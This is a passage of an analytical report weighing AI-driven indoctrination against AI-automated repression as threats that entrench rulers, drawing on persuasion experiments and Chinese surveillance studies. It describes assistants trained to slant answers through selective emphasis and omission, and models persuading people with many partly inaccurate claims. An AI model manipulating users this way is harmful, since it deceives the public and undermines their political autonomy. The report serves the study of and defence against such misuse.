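# AI indoctrination or automated repression: which to defend against first

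## What are the two dangers, and what would it mean to put one first?

Artificial intelligence could help rulers stay in power in two ways. In AI indoctrination, a government or company trains an AI assistant (a general-purpose chatbot or agent that the public uses for information, advice and work) to favor a political doctrine in its answers, then uses the assistant to change what a population believes and wants over months or years. In automated repression, a government uses AI to identify, track, deter or punish its opponents with few or no human staff, so that people who still want change cannot pursue it.

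Both dangers lead toward entrenchment, where a ruler, party or small group has become very hard to remove by elections, protest, defection or coup. People who work on AI governance and safety have limited money, staff and political goodwill, so they have to decide which danger to limit first.

### Why rulers need both citizens and enforcers

In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume tried to explain how a few people govern a great many. He reasoned that force always lies with the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant beliefs about whether the government serves the general advantage, and about who has a right to power and to property. He granted that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects against their will, like animals, but the despot still had to lead the guards who did the driving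 "like men, by their opinion". Even rule by fear rests on opinion, Hume argued, because one man's bodily force reaches only a small way and the rest of a tyrant's power depends on what other people believe about him.

Romania in 1989 is a good modern example, which Milan Svolik recounts at the start of *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. After riots in the town of Timişoara, the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 demanded that he step down. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and he fell once the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest.

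Insiders remove dictators more often than the public does. Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit was clear. Insiders from the ruler's circle, the government or the security forces removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassinations and foreign interventions account for the other 36. Each exit is counted in only one category, so we can't tell from these figures how often insiders acted because they saw the public turning against the ruler, or how often an uprising succeeded because soldiers stood aside.

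Johannes Gerschewski, in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, divides the work of keeping both groups in line into legitimating the regime to ordinary citizens, repressing the opposition and co-opting the elite, and he argues that regimes usually lack the resources to do all three well. The tasks also interfere with each other. Repressing popular discontent makes a regime less legitimate, and rigging elections deprives it of information. Gerschewski found a 1967 memo by an East German official stationed in North Korea that describes a polling booth with an unsharpened pencil. Officials there forced an older woman to hand in a blank ballot, which gave the regime a vote but no information about what she thought.

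AI could ease these constraints. A government that controls the AI assistants its citizens consult every day can argue its case to each of them separately, at little cost. If it can also read and interpret what they write, it can find out what they think without holding an honest election. Hume's argument assumes that one man can subdue only a few others by force, which would no longer be true if he had machines that could follow, detain or shoot people.

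Each of the two dangers can affect both groups. Soldiers and police officers use assistants too, so a slanted assistant might also influence their loyalty. Surveillance can deter generals from staging a coup as well as students from marching.

Not every AI system would carry out a ruler's repression, since much depends on how its developer trains it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a constitution for them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes the constitution's comparison between Claude and a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". The constitution directs Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, but a ruler who commissions his own models has no reason to include such a clause.

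### What each danger looks like

China already uses some of the tools behind both dangers. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) is a study of these tools published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. It describes government systems that predict public demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates, according to CNN's *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (2025). These systems are an early stage of automated repression, in which software identifies the threat and people presumably still act on it. In the fully developed form, machines would take most of those actions too.

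*The state is using generative AI to engineer reality through informational gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Fergus Ryan by the civil-society alliance CIVICUS, provides the example for indoctrination. Ryan, who co-wrote the study, says that Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot censor and reshape descriptions of politically sensitive images. If a user uploads a photograph of a protest, for instance, the assistant might decline to describe it, which is censorship, the withholding of information. Or it might describe the protesters as rioters and the police as keeping order. The second response is ideological alignment, which means that someone has trained or instructed the assistant to give answers that favor a state's or owner's doctrine. Ideological alignment is the means of AI indoctrination. The interview does not establish whether Qwen or Ernie Bot has actually changed what Chinese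 users believe.

Slanted answers need a different remedy from censorship. A person who gets a refusal may notice the gap and look elsewhere, but a person who gets a slanted answer has no obvious reason to keep looking. Restoring missing facts would not remove the slant, because an answer can mislead without saying anything false. Anthropic's rules for Claude list technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature among the ways to create a false impression. Anthropic also takes small nudges seriously because Claude talks with so many people at once that a nudge from it could affect society far more than the same nudge from one individual.

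AI indoctrination also differs from election persuasion. A campaign that uses a chatbot to win votes tries to influence one decision by a set date, and in a working democracy the other side can answer and voters can choose again a few years later. Indoctrination has no deadline and would act through thousands of ordinary exchanges about history homework, the news or a dispute at work, many of which the user would not think of as political. An experiment that measures opinions before and after a single conversation is therefore good evidence about campaign persuasion but only indirect evidence about indoctrination.

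### Amodei's four tools

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave one of the leading statements of the problem in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published in January 2026. The essay is about the risks of AI systems much stronger than those of the time. He imagines millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He first argues that present autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Autocracies that run on AI would not face those limits.

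He lists four tools that worry him most:

- Fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones that could defeat an army or follow every citizen around.
- AI surveillance that reads and makes sense of the world's electronic communications and produces a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.
- AI propaganda, by which he means a personal agent that gets to know someone over years and uses the knowledge to shape their opinions. He thinks this would be far more powerful than anything people now fear from TikTok.
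- Strategic decision-making, or a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a ruler on diplomacy, military strategy and the best use of the other tools.

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for national defense except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He therefore draws "bright red lines" against domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which he considers entirely illegitimate. He considers autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder cases because democracies have legitimate defensive uses for them. He asks for extreme care and oversight in these cases, and his main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

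He does not think existing law limits surveillance enough. He suggests the US government could probably record all public conversations, such as those on street corners, without violating the constitution. Nobody could previously have sorted through that much talk, but an AI system could transcribe it and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since made such limits a practical matter.

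Of the items on Amodei's list, propaganda belongs to indoctrination, while surveillance belongs to repression, as do autonomous weapons once a government turns them on its own population. Strategic advice could serve either. His red line therefore splits automated repression in two. He rules out the system that finds a dissident but treats the drone that might then pursue that person as negotiable.

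He also never says whether surveillance or propaganda is more urgent. He ranks actors instead: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large datacenters, then AI companies. When he discusses the two tools together, he says propaganda could keep a population loyal under a level of repression that most populations would rebel against, and that the combination might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment of alarm. The defense he lists first, refusing to sell advanced chips to China, does not require ranking the two tools.

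Amodei has critics and a stake in the outcome. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would hurt open AI models, and that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, has made a similar accusation. It also notes Anthropic's defense contract, worth up to $200 million, and its partnership with Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. These are reasons to be cautious about his forecasts and about his decision, which he admits is awkward for an AI executive, to rank AI companies last, but they do little to show that the tools he describes would fail.

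### Three tests, applied to the next unit of effort

This report compares the two dangers using three tests. Decisiveness is how much losing one of the two tools changes a ruler's chance of being removed. Tractability is how far feasible effort can limit a tool, given who controls it. Verifiability is whether outsiders can check that the organization using a tool keeps to a limit. Verifiability is a separate test because rulers and companies face almost no consequences for breaking a promise that outsiders can't check.

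Decisiveness is a difference between two probabilities:

decisiveness of a tool = chance of removal without that tool − chance of removal with both tools

As an invented example, suppose a ruler who has both tools faces a 5% chance of losing power over ten years. Without automated repression the chance would be 20%, and without slanted assistants it would be 8%. Repression then has a decisiveness of 15 percentage points, and indoctrination has a decisiveness of 3.

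A serious weakness of the measure is that the tools may be substitutes. If either one is enough to keep the ruler safe, removing just one leaves the chance at 5%, so both tools score zero, even though removing both might raise it to 40%. Gerschewski argues that combinations of factors that fit together stabilize autocracies, and he deliberately avoids weighing the factors one by one.

Putting one danger first means giving it the next million dollars, the next researcher or the next bill. Even a perfect measure of decisiveness would not settle that choice, because the worse danger is not always where extra resources do the most good. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, for example, judges problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. Its article on stable totalitarianism, meaning totalitarian rule that lasts for millennia or forever, describes the outcome as possibly worse than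 extinction but places the problem somewhat below the organization's highest priorities, mainly because a rough calculation puts the probability under 1%. The article adds that war, resistance and failed successions, which have typically brought such regimes down, are hard for individuals to influence. It also considers existing spending. Related work on human rights and democracy receives perhaps $10 million to $100 million, but if some of NATO's military spending (almost $1.2 trillion in 2023) also counts as effective opposition to totalitarianism, an extra donation achieves much less.

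Suppose automated repression protects rulers five times as well as indoctrination does. Another million dollars should still go toward defending against indoctrination if it would barely affect police surveillance but would pay for a working check on the slant of widely used AI assistants. The priority can change as the work proceeds, because the cheapest gains tend to be made first. Putting one danger first means saying where effort should go now, and it leaves room to work on the other later.

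There may be a good deal of inexpensive work left to do on both dangers. Researchers at the Australian institute complain in The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) that what Silicon Valley calls AI safety leaves out protecting society from abuse by governments.

### Three settings and three possible answers

The tests can give different results depending on who holds the tools, and three settings cover most of the cases.

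In established autocracies, the government already controls the police and the courts and can dictate what domestic AI companies build. V-Dem, a research institute cited by 80,000 Hours, classifies about half the world's countries as autocratic, though few of them develop leading AI models. Outsiders have little direct influence over what happens in established autocracies.

In democracies whose checks are weakening, courts, legislatures and the press can still impose limits, but perhaps not for long. Amodei notes that some democracies are already losing the safeguards that keep the army and intelligence services from turning on the population. AI tools add to the problem because they need so few operators that a leader can bypass officials who would have refused to take part.

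AI companies have no police force and no legal right to coerce anyone, so they mostly can't carry out automated repression unless they work for a state. But some of them have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users, whom they could indoctrinate.

People who put repression first can argue that a ruler with obedient machines no longer needs public support, so limits on slanted assistants would be useless once those machines exist. People who put indoctrination first can argue that a population that has stopped wanting change will not demand limits on surveillance or vote for people who would impose them, and that assistants are already spreading through ordinary life. A third option is to begin with defenses that work against both, on the grounds that the tools may be substitutes for each other and that the same few governments and companies control the AI systems behind each. But a defense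 broad enough to cover both dangers may do only a little against either.

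## How far can a slanted assistant change what people believe?

People who want to limit indoctrination first assume that a slanted assistant can change what a population believes and make the change last. Researchers have tested the first half many times and shown that a single conversation with an AI system can shift opinions on ordinary political questions. They know much less about what happens to those opinions over the following months. Nobody has studied a population that grew up with one slanted assistant, because ChatGPT, the first assistant to reach a mass public, only came out in late 2022.

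An assistant could argue openly for the ruler's side. It could also leave out inconvenient facts, slant the summaries and drafts people ask for, or gain a user's trust over years and then exploit it. Most of the experiments deal with open argument, the easiest of these to test.

### Direct argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paired each of 76,977 British adults with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group did. The team estimates that a system combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9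 points, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. These figures are average movements along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to supply evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values moved people less than either. Many of the extra claims were wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply evidence and 78% of the time under other instructions. But the errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to invent information became slightly less accurate and persuaded people no better. A government could probably get most of the persuasive effect with true claims chosen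 to support one side.

Someone outside the leading AI companies could do this too. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change minds about candidates during real campaigns, which ought to be harder. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. The shift was about 10 points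 in Canada and Poland and smaller in the United States, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Facts mattered here too, since the chatbots in one trial lost about half their persuasiveness when the researchers forbade them to use facts and evidence, according to The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state.

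Rulers have always been able to hire human persuaders, so it matters how AI compares with good ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against several groups of people in experiments at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 and members of the public by 8.2.

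The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any moment in their old conversations, but their results barely improved. The coached debaters tied with the AI only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its output from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore came from the volume of its claims, and a state could use that advantage against dissidents who have to type their own replies. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

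A ruler's hold on office depends partly on people's opinions, but also on whether they act on them. A further experiment compared AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects from a similar test in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a conversation's effect on attitudes can be a poor guide to its effect on behavior, and that fact-heavy argument does less to make people act than to change their minds. Most rulers would be content if people did nothing. Persuading someone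 to stay home from a demonstration may be easier than persuading them to donate, but donation and petition experiments can't test that.

### Slanted answers and summaries

Most people don't open an assistant to argue about politics. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to ordinary use in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats and gave each a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no added slant. The participants asked about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law. They mostly used the chatbot like a search engine, and around four in five began by asking what the topic was.

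The slant influenced people even when it opposed their own party. Democrats who had used the conservative model became more favorable to conservative causes than Democrats who had used the neutral one, and Republicans who had used the liberal model became less favorable to those causes. In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. After consulting the conservative model, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7% and raised veterans' services by 5.5%. Republicans who consulted the liberal model raised education by 5.0% and cut public safety by 6.6%. Participants who recognized the bias were no less affected by it, although those who said they knew more about AI were affected slightly less.

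Two things limit what we can conclude from these results. First, people have weak opinions about the Lacey Act, so a first impression can move them a long way. Second, on the topics liberals usually support, the neutral model also moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, and the deliberately liberal model moved them no further. The neutral model apparently had an unintended slant as strong as the one the researchers built into the liberal model.

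Accidental slant also turned up in an experiment on history. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes how people read about little-known historical events and then gave their views on related questions, such as whether labor strikes are appropriate. Some read the Wikipedia entry, and others read a GPT-4o summary that was liberal, conservative, or neutral by request. All the AI summaries were factually accurate and differed only in framing, tone and emphasis. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that the summaries influenced opinions both in ways the researchers had anticipated and in ways they had not.

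This is also the closest the experiments come to testing selective omission, because emphasizing some facts in a short text means saying less about others. But they don't separate the effect of omission from that of tone. Omission is also hard to study this way because if an assistant never mentions a massacre, the reader has no opinion about it to measure. Research on censorship is a better guide to the effects of omission.

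### Help with writing

A slanted assistant can also influence people while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favor one answer. Independent judges found that the assistant's opinion showed up in the posts, and in a survey afterwards, the writers' own opinions had shifted the same way.

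Researchers also tested this with autocomplete, which offers to finish a sentence as you type. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reprints the abstract from the March 2026 issue of *Science Advances*. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's attitudes moved toward the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, so the effect isn't limited to questions people haven't thought about. The news site Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that attitudes moved by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. It adds that people's views shifted even when they rejected the suggested text, that most didn't notice the bias, and that warning them about it made little difference.

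One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing alone search their memory for something to say, while people with an assistant suggesting text spend their effort judging and extending its ideas. A person can reject a particular suggestion and still end up thinking about the subject in the assistant's terms.

This may be the most useful kind of influence for a ruler, because it doesn't require users to be interested in politics. A civil servant drafting a memo or a teenager finishing an essay on national history will keep using the tool because it saves them time. But the writing experiments measured attitudes just after a single task, so they don't show whether a year of such drafting has a cumulative effect.

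### Weeks and years with one assistant

Amodei's worry about a personal agent that shapes someone's opinions over years is the hardest to test. A few studies have followed users for several weeks.

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each talked to one AI model about one topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each session, they reported how far the conversation had changed their views. The dataset will help researchers study how persuasion develops, but it can't settle the question about indoctrination because the models had no instructions to promote a doctrine and there was no comparison group without AI. Also, only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so those who stayed were probably unusually willing to talk to a chatbot.

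*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more intensive trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and eager for friendship with some users and cold and formal with others. Some participants discussed personal matters and others debated UK policy.

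People found the friendly model more engaging, but its lead fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment grew over the same period, and participants became sadder each week about the conversations ending. People who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than people who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month. If reliance makes people easier to influence, which the trial wasn't designed to establish, an assistant that helps with grief and family quarrels would indoctrinate people more effectively than one that lectures about politics. A third of the participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

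So far, knowing more about the user has made models only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model information about the person increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing the argument added more than 1 point. Kirk and colleagues found that a model with access to earlier chats was no more engaging or likeable than one without. These results weaken the claim that having a user's profile makes an assistant a master manipulator. But the profiles in the persuasion experiments held only a few demographic facts and a short explanation of the person's initial view. The experiments didn't test an agent that has handled someone's calendar and messages and heard their worries since school, which would know far more and might also control which news they see and whom they hear from.

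### How quickly the effects fade

Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears. In their first experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the change in candidate preference lasted more than a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study, found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was still present about two weeks later among the 47 participants who came back.

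The study comparing AI with expert human persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on willingness to donate at follow-up.

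How much the 1.9 points matter depends on the effect of repeated conversations. If each conversation about an issue leaves a shift of 1.9 points and these shifts add up, ten conversations would leave a shift of 19 points, which is large. If the later conversations only repeat arguments the person has already heard, ten might leave little more than one does. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the shifts add up as a question for future research, and it is probably the most important unknown about AI indoctrination.

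The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. These figures come from different experiments with different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a conversation has a large temporary effect and a small lasting one. The participants also returned to ordinary life in Britain, where they could hear opposing views from newspapers, opposition parties and relatives. Some of the fading may have come from hearing those views, which a government that controls the media can prevent.

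### What schools and censors have achieved

Governments have been trying to shape beliefs for much longer than AI companies have, and two studies of China show what they can achieve. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues studied a reform of Chinese high-school textbooks. The government wrote down the attitudes it wanted the new curriculum to produce, and introduced the curriculum at different times in different provinces between 2004 and 2010. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and could compare those from the same province who had started high school just before and just after the change.

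Students who had used the new textbooks thought better of China's system of government, held different views on democracy and were more skeptical of free markets. The evidence on whether they behaved differently was mixed. A curriculum is fairly similar to a slanted assistant because both are authoritative and people use them for practical reasons over several years. The attitudes also lasted at least into university, far longer than the effects of one conversation with a chatbot. But the surveyed students were among the country's best at passing exams on those textbooks, so the curriculum may have influenced them more than it influenced other students. They might also have learned which answers to give, although the researchers asked for their personal opinions.

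In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tried to undo the state's influence by giving students in Beijing free software to get around internet censorship. They followed the students for 18 months. Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half the students never used the software, and those who did spent hardly any time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers then encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly through quizzes with rewards for right answers. These students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. Their knowledge, beliefs, political attitudes and plans changed considerably, and the changes lasted.

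This experiment supports both sides of the argument. It shows that omission works, because students who started reading what the government had hidden changed their views. They hadn't missed it beforehand, so a ruler can shut out a rival source without blocking it perfectly. However, a period of reading foreign news was enough to change the students' views even though they had grown up with the state's schools and media. If indoctrination by assistants is similar, the beliefs it produces will last only as long as people see little else.

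*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), an American field experiment, similarly found that simply recommending particular creators of political videos to young adults raised engagement only modestly. When participants were also given quiz incentives to follow progressive-minded creators, their policy attitudes moved to the left, although most of these creators produced no more than 20 minutes of content a week. Small, regular amounts of content can shift opinions if people have a reason to keep coming back, and people already return to an assistant to get their work done.

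### Would it amount to loyalty?

Moving someone a few points on a policy is a much smaller change than making them loyal to a ruler. For one of their main sets of issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose questions with moderate public support, which leave room for opinions to shift. Loyalty depends on much more than a policy opinion, including a person's wages, their family's safety and what they think of the alternatives. A laid-off worker still knows he has lost his job even if an assistant tells him the economy is thriving.

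People in autocracies may also distrust an assistant if they know who controls it, but the experiments suggest that distrust is a weaker defense than one would hope. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it persuaded them anyway. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that a general warning before talking to a persuasive model gives people some protection. In one of its experiments, another group also learned the model's motives, which makes that group the closest match for citizens who know that their assistant works for the state. But all of these participants lacked the long experience of official lies that a citizen of an autocracy might have, so the experiments could underestimate how much such citizens would discount what they hear.

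Where there is a market, users who dislike an assistant's slant can switch to another. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how conservative social media companies have built chatbots such as Gab AI and Truth Search to counter what they regard as liberal bias in mainstream ones. Such products will mostly attract people who already share their slant, which makes a country more divided but not more obedient to anyone. The disinformation researcher Ethan Porter told The Spokesman-Review that it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots" outside an experiment. This is a good point about campaign bots, which he was discussing, but it applies much less to an assistant that people already use for other reasons.

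In a 2026 Pew survey cited by Tanvi Prem and Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, 42% of American adults said they use AI chatbots to search for information. 27% of American voters said they asked AI tools about elections at least monthly in a 2024 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center. Chatbots were still a minor source of political information in the British survey behind *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). In the previous four weeks, 9% of respondents had used them for it, compared with 54% for television. The paper also found that assistants can leave people better informed, so heavy use is dangerous only if someone has slanted the assistant.

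The best reply to the point about fading is that people use assistants daily, and someone who hears the same slant every morning doesn't have ten months to forget it. Growing up with one assistant would influence people even more, because children have fewer existing beliefs to compete with it. The textbook study makes this plausible. The fading results don't count against it, because they come from adults who had one conversation about a subject they could already read about elsewhere.

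## How far does automated surveillance keep a government in power?

A government that can't change what people want can still try to stop them from acting on it. Surveillance helps by making the police more likely to find and punish people who protest or organize. The main causal study found that facial recognition reduced local unrest in China once the police had it. It is much harder to say whether such tools have ever saved a national government. Their effectiveness depends heavily on whether the police are looking for someone they already suspect or trying to predict which of millions of strangers will become a threat.

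### From collection to punishment

Automated repression has five steps. The police collect data about people, identify who appears in it, predict who might cause trouble, deter people from causing it, and punish those who do. AI has changed some of these steps much more than others.

Long before AI, states could collect more surveillance data than they could use. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of Chinese urban surveillance, describes a national network of 20 million cameras and quotes a 2017 article that likened 50,000 cameras to "50,000 sleepless police officers". Footage is of little use unless someone or something watches it, but software can now do that. Language models could monitor written messages and phone calls in the same way, the kind of surveillance Amodei describes.

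Facial recognition software identifies people by measuring features such as the distance between the eyes and the contour of the jaw, turning the measurements into a numerical template, and comparing it with a database. As The New Indian Express' *When the state never forgets* points out, an officer watching a rally of 50,000 people could once identify only a handful of them and would have forgotten nearly all the faces by evening. A computer can store every face and put a name to it years later, though it can also get the name wrong. Delhi's police have counted any match above 80% similarity as positive, but that score measures how alike two templates are, not how many matches are correct.

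Prediction is a different task, because the police have no record of a future act. They have to guess what people might do from their movements, contacts and messages. China does this in Xinjiang by combining biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population, according to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026).

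Deterrence depends on what people believe the police can do. EA Crux Project's *Political Power Lock-in* quotes Oxford research on a case in Argentina. Two days before a major demonstration, the government threatened to identify demonstrators with facial recognition and cut their social benefits, and few people turned up. The threat probably reduced turnout, although we don't know how many would have come without it.

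Officials in democracies can intimidate people this way too. Nicole Cleland, a Minnesota volunteer who observes US immigration agents at work, says that in January 2026 an agent she had never met addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition (Biometric Update, *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*). But Gaétan Nandong argues in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can also give citizens an opportunity to coordinate if they have access to public information.

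AI has probably changed punishment least. Officers still make most arrests and courts pass sentences, so a regime depends on people who can shirk or disobey, a point Lian (2026) emphasizes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*. Software can already impose a few penalties itself, such as blocking someone from traveling, and machines that replaced human enforcers would reduce that dependence much more.

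### Facial recognition and protest in China

The main causal evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). Its data stop in 2020, before the police could use anything like ChatGPT to read what people write. *AI-tocracy* uses GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats (such as boycott threats) in China between 2014 and 2020. The researchers also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found about 28,000 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

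Police buy more facial recognition after unrest, and places with recent unrest tend to have more of it later. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if the technology caused protests. The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They used 18 weather measurements, along with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture (an administrative area below a province) would have. Then they checked whether weather that favors protest led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more facial recognition.

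One standard deviation more facial recognition, roughly the difference between an average prefecture and a well-equipped one, cut the effect of good weather on unrest by a quarter, so weather that would normally have added four incidents added three. One standard deviation more of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras combined cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which would make sense if nobody was watching the footage.

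The researchers found no similar effect when public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, bought facial recognition. This makes it less likely that prefectures with a lot of facial recognition have fewer protests just because they have better local governments. But police purchases, unlike the weather, aren't random, so well-equipped prefectures might still differ from others in some way that the researchers didn't measure. The main estimate is also statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it reaches the 5% level when they control for population.

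Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought surveillance technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a supplier had released about 49% more software and was about three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues therefore see a cycle in which protests lead the police to buy surveillance technology and the purchases pay for improvements to it.

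This is good evidence that facial recognition can reduce local unrest, but it doesn't show how likely the Communist Party is to lose power. Beraja and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI "yet". Most local incidents don't threaten the national government, but they still matter to a ruler because one can grow into a national uprising, as the riots in Timişoara did in Romania.

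More recently, researchers have mostly looked for the technology's limits. Carrozza and colleagues point out that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in protests even as surveillance has spread. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the count would still rise if protests grew by half with facial recognition but would have doubled without it. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may well be suppressing some dissent.

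They also point out that China had neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations watching people long before it had facial recognition, so AI added to a system that already worked. A government without such a network could gain much more from buying a ready-made AI system. If so, the Chinese estimates may understate what the same tools would do for a leader who is still dismantling a democracy.

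### More prisoners and less welfare

Facial recognition might reduce protest by frightening people or by helping the police arrest organizers. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that arrests do go up. Xu argues that frightened citizens hide what they think, so a dictator can't tell committed opponents from the mildly discontented. The dictator therefore has to provide benefits for everyone to keep the discontented from joining the committed opponents in a protest. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can jail them and spend less on everyone else.

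Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese surveillance program that the Ministry of Public Security began in 1998. In the first phase, local police got population databases, internet monitoring tools and ID scanners in places such as hotels and train stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The next phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Because the equipment arrived in stages, Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with those in counties that didn't.

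After completing the first phase, counties spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method, and their welfare spending grew more slowly. The camera pilots led to about 0.1 extra political prisoners per county each year, almost doubling the average of 0.13.

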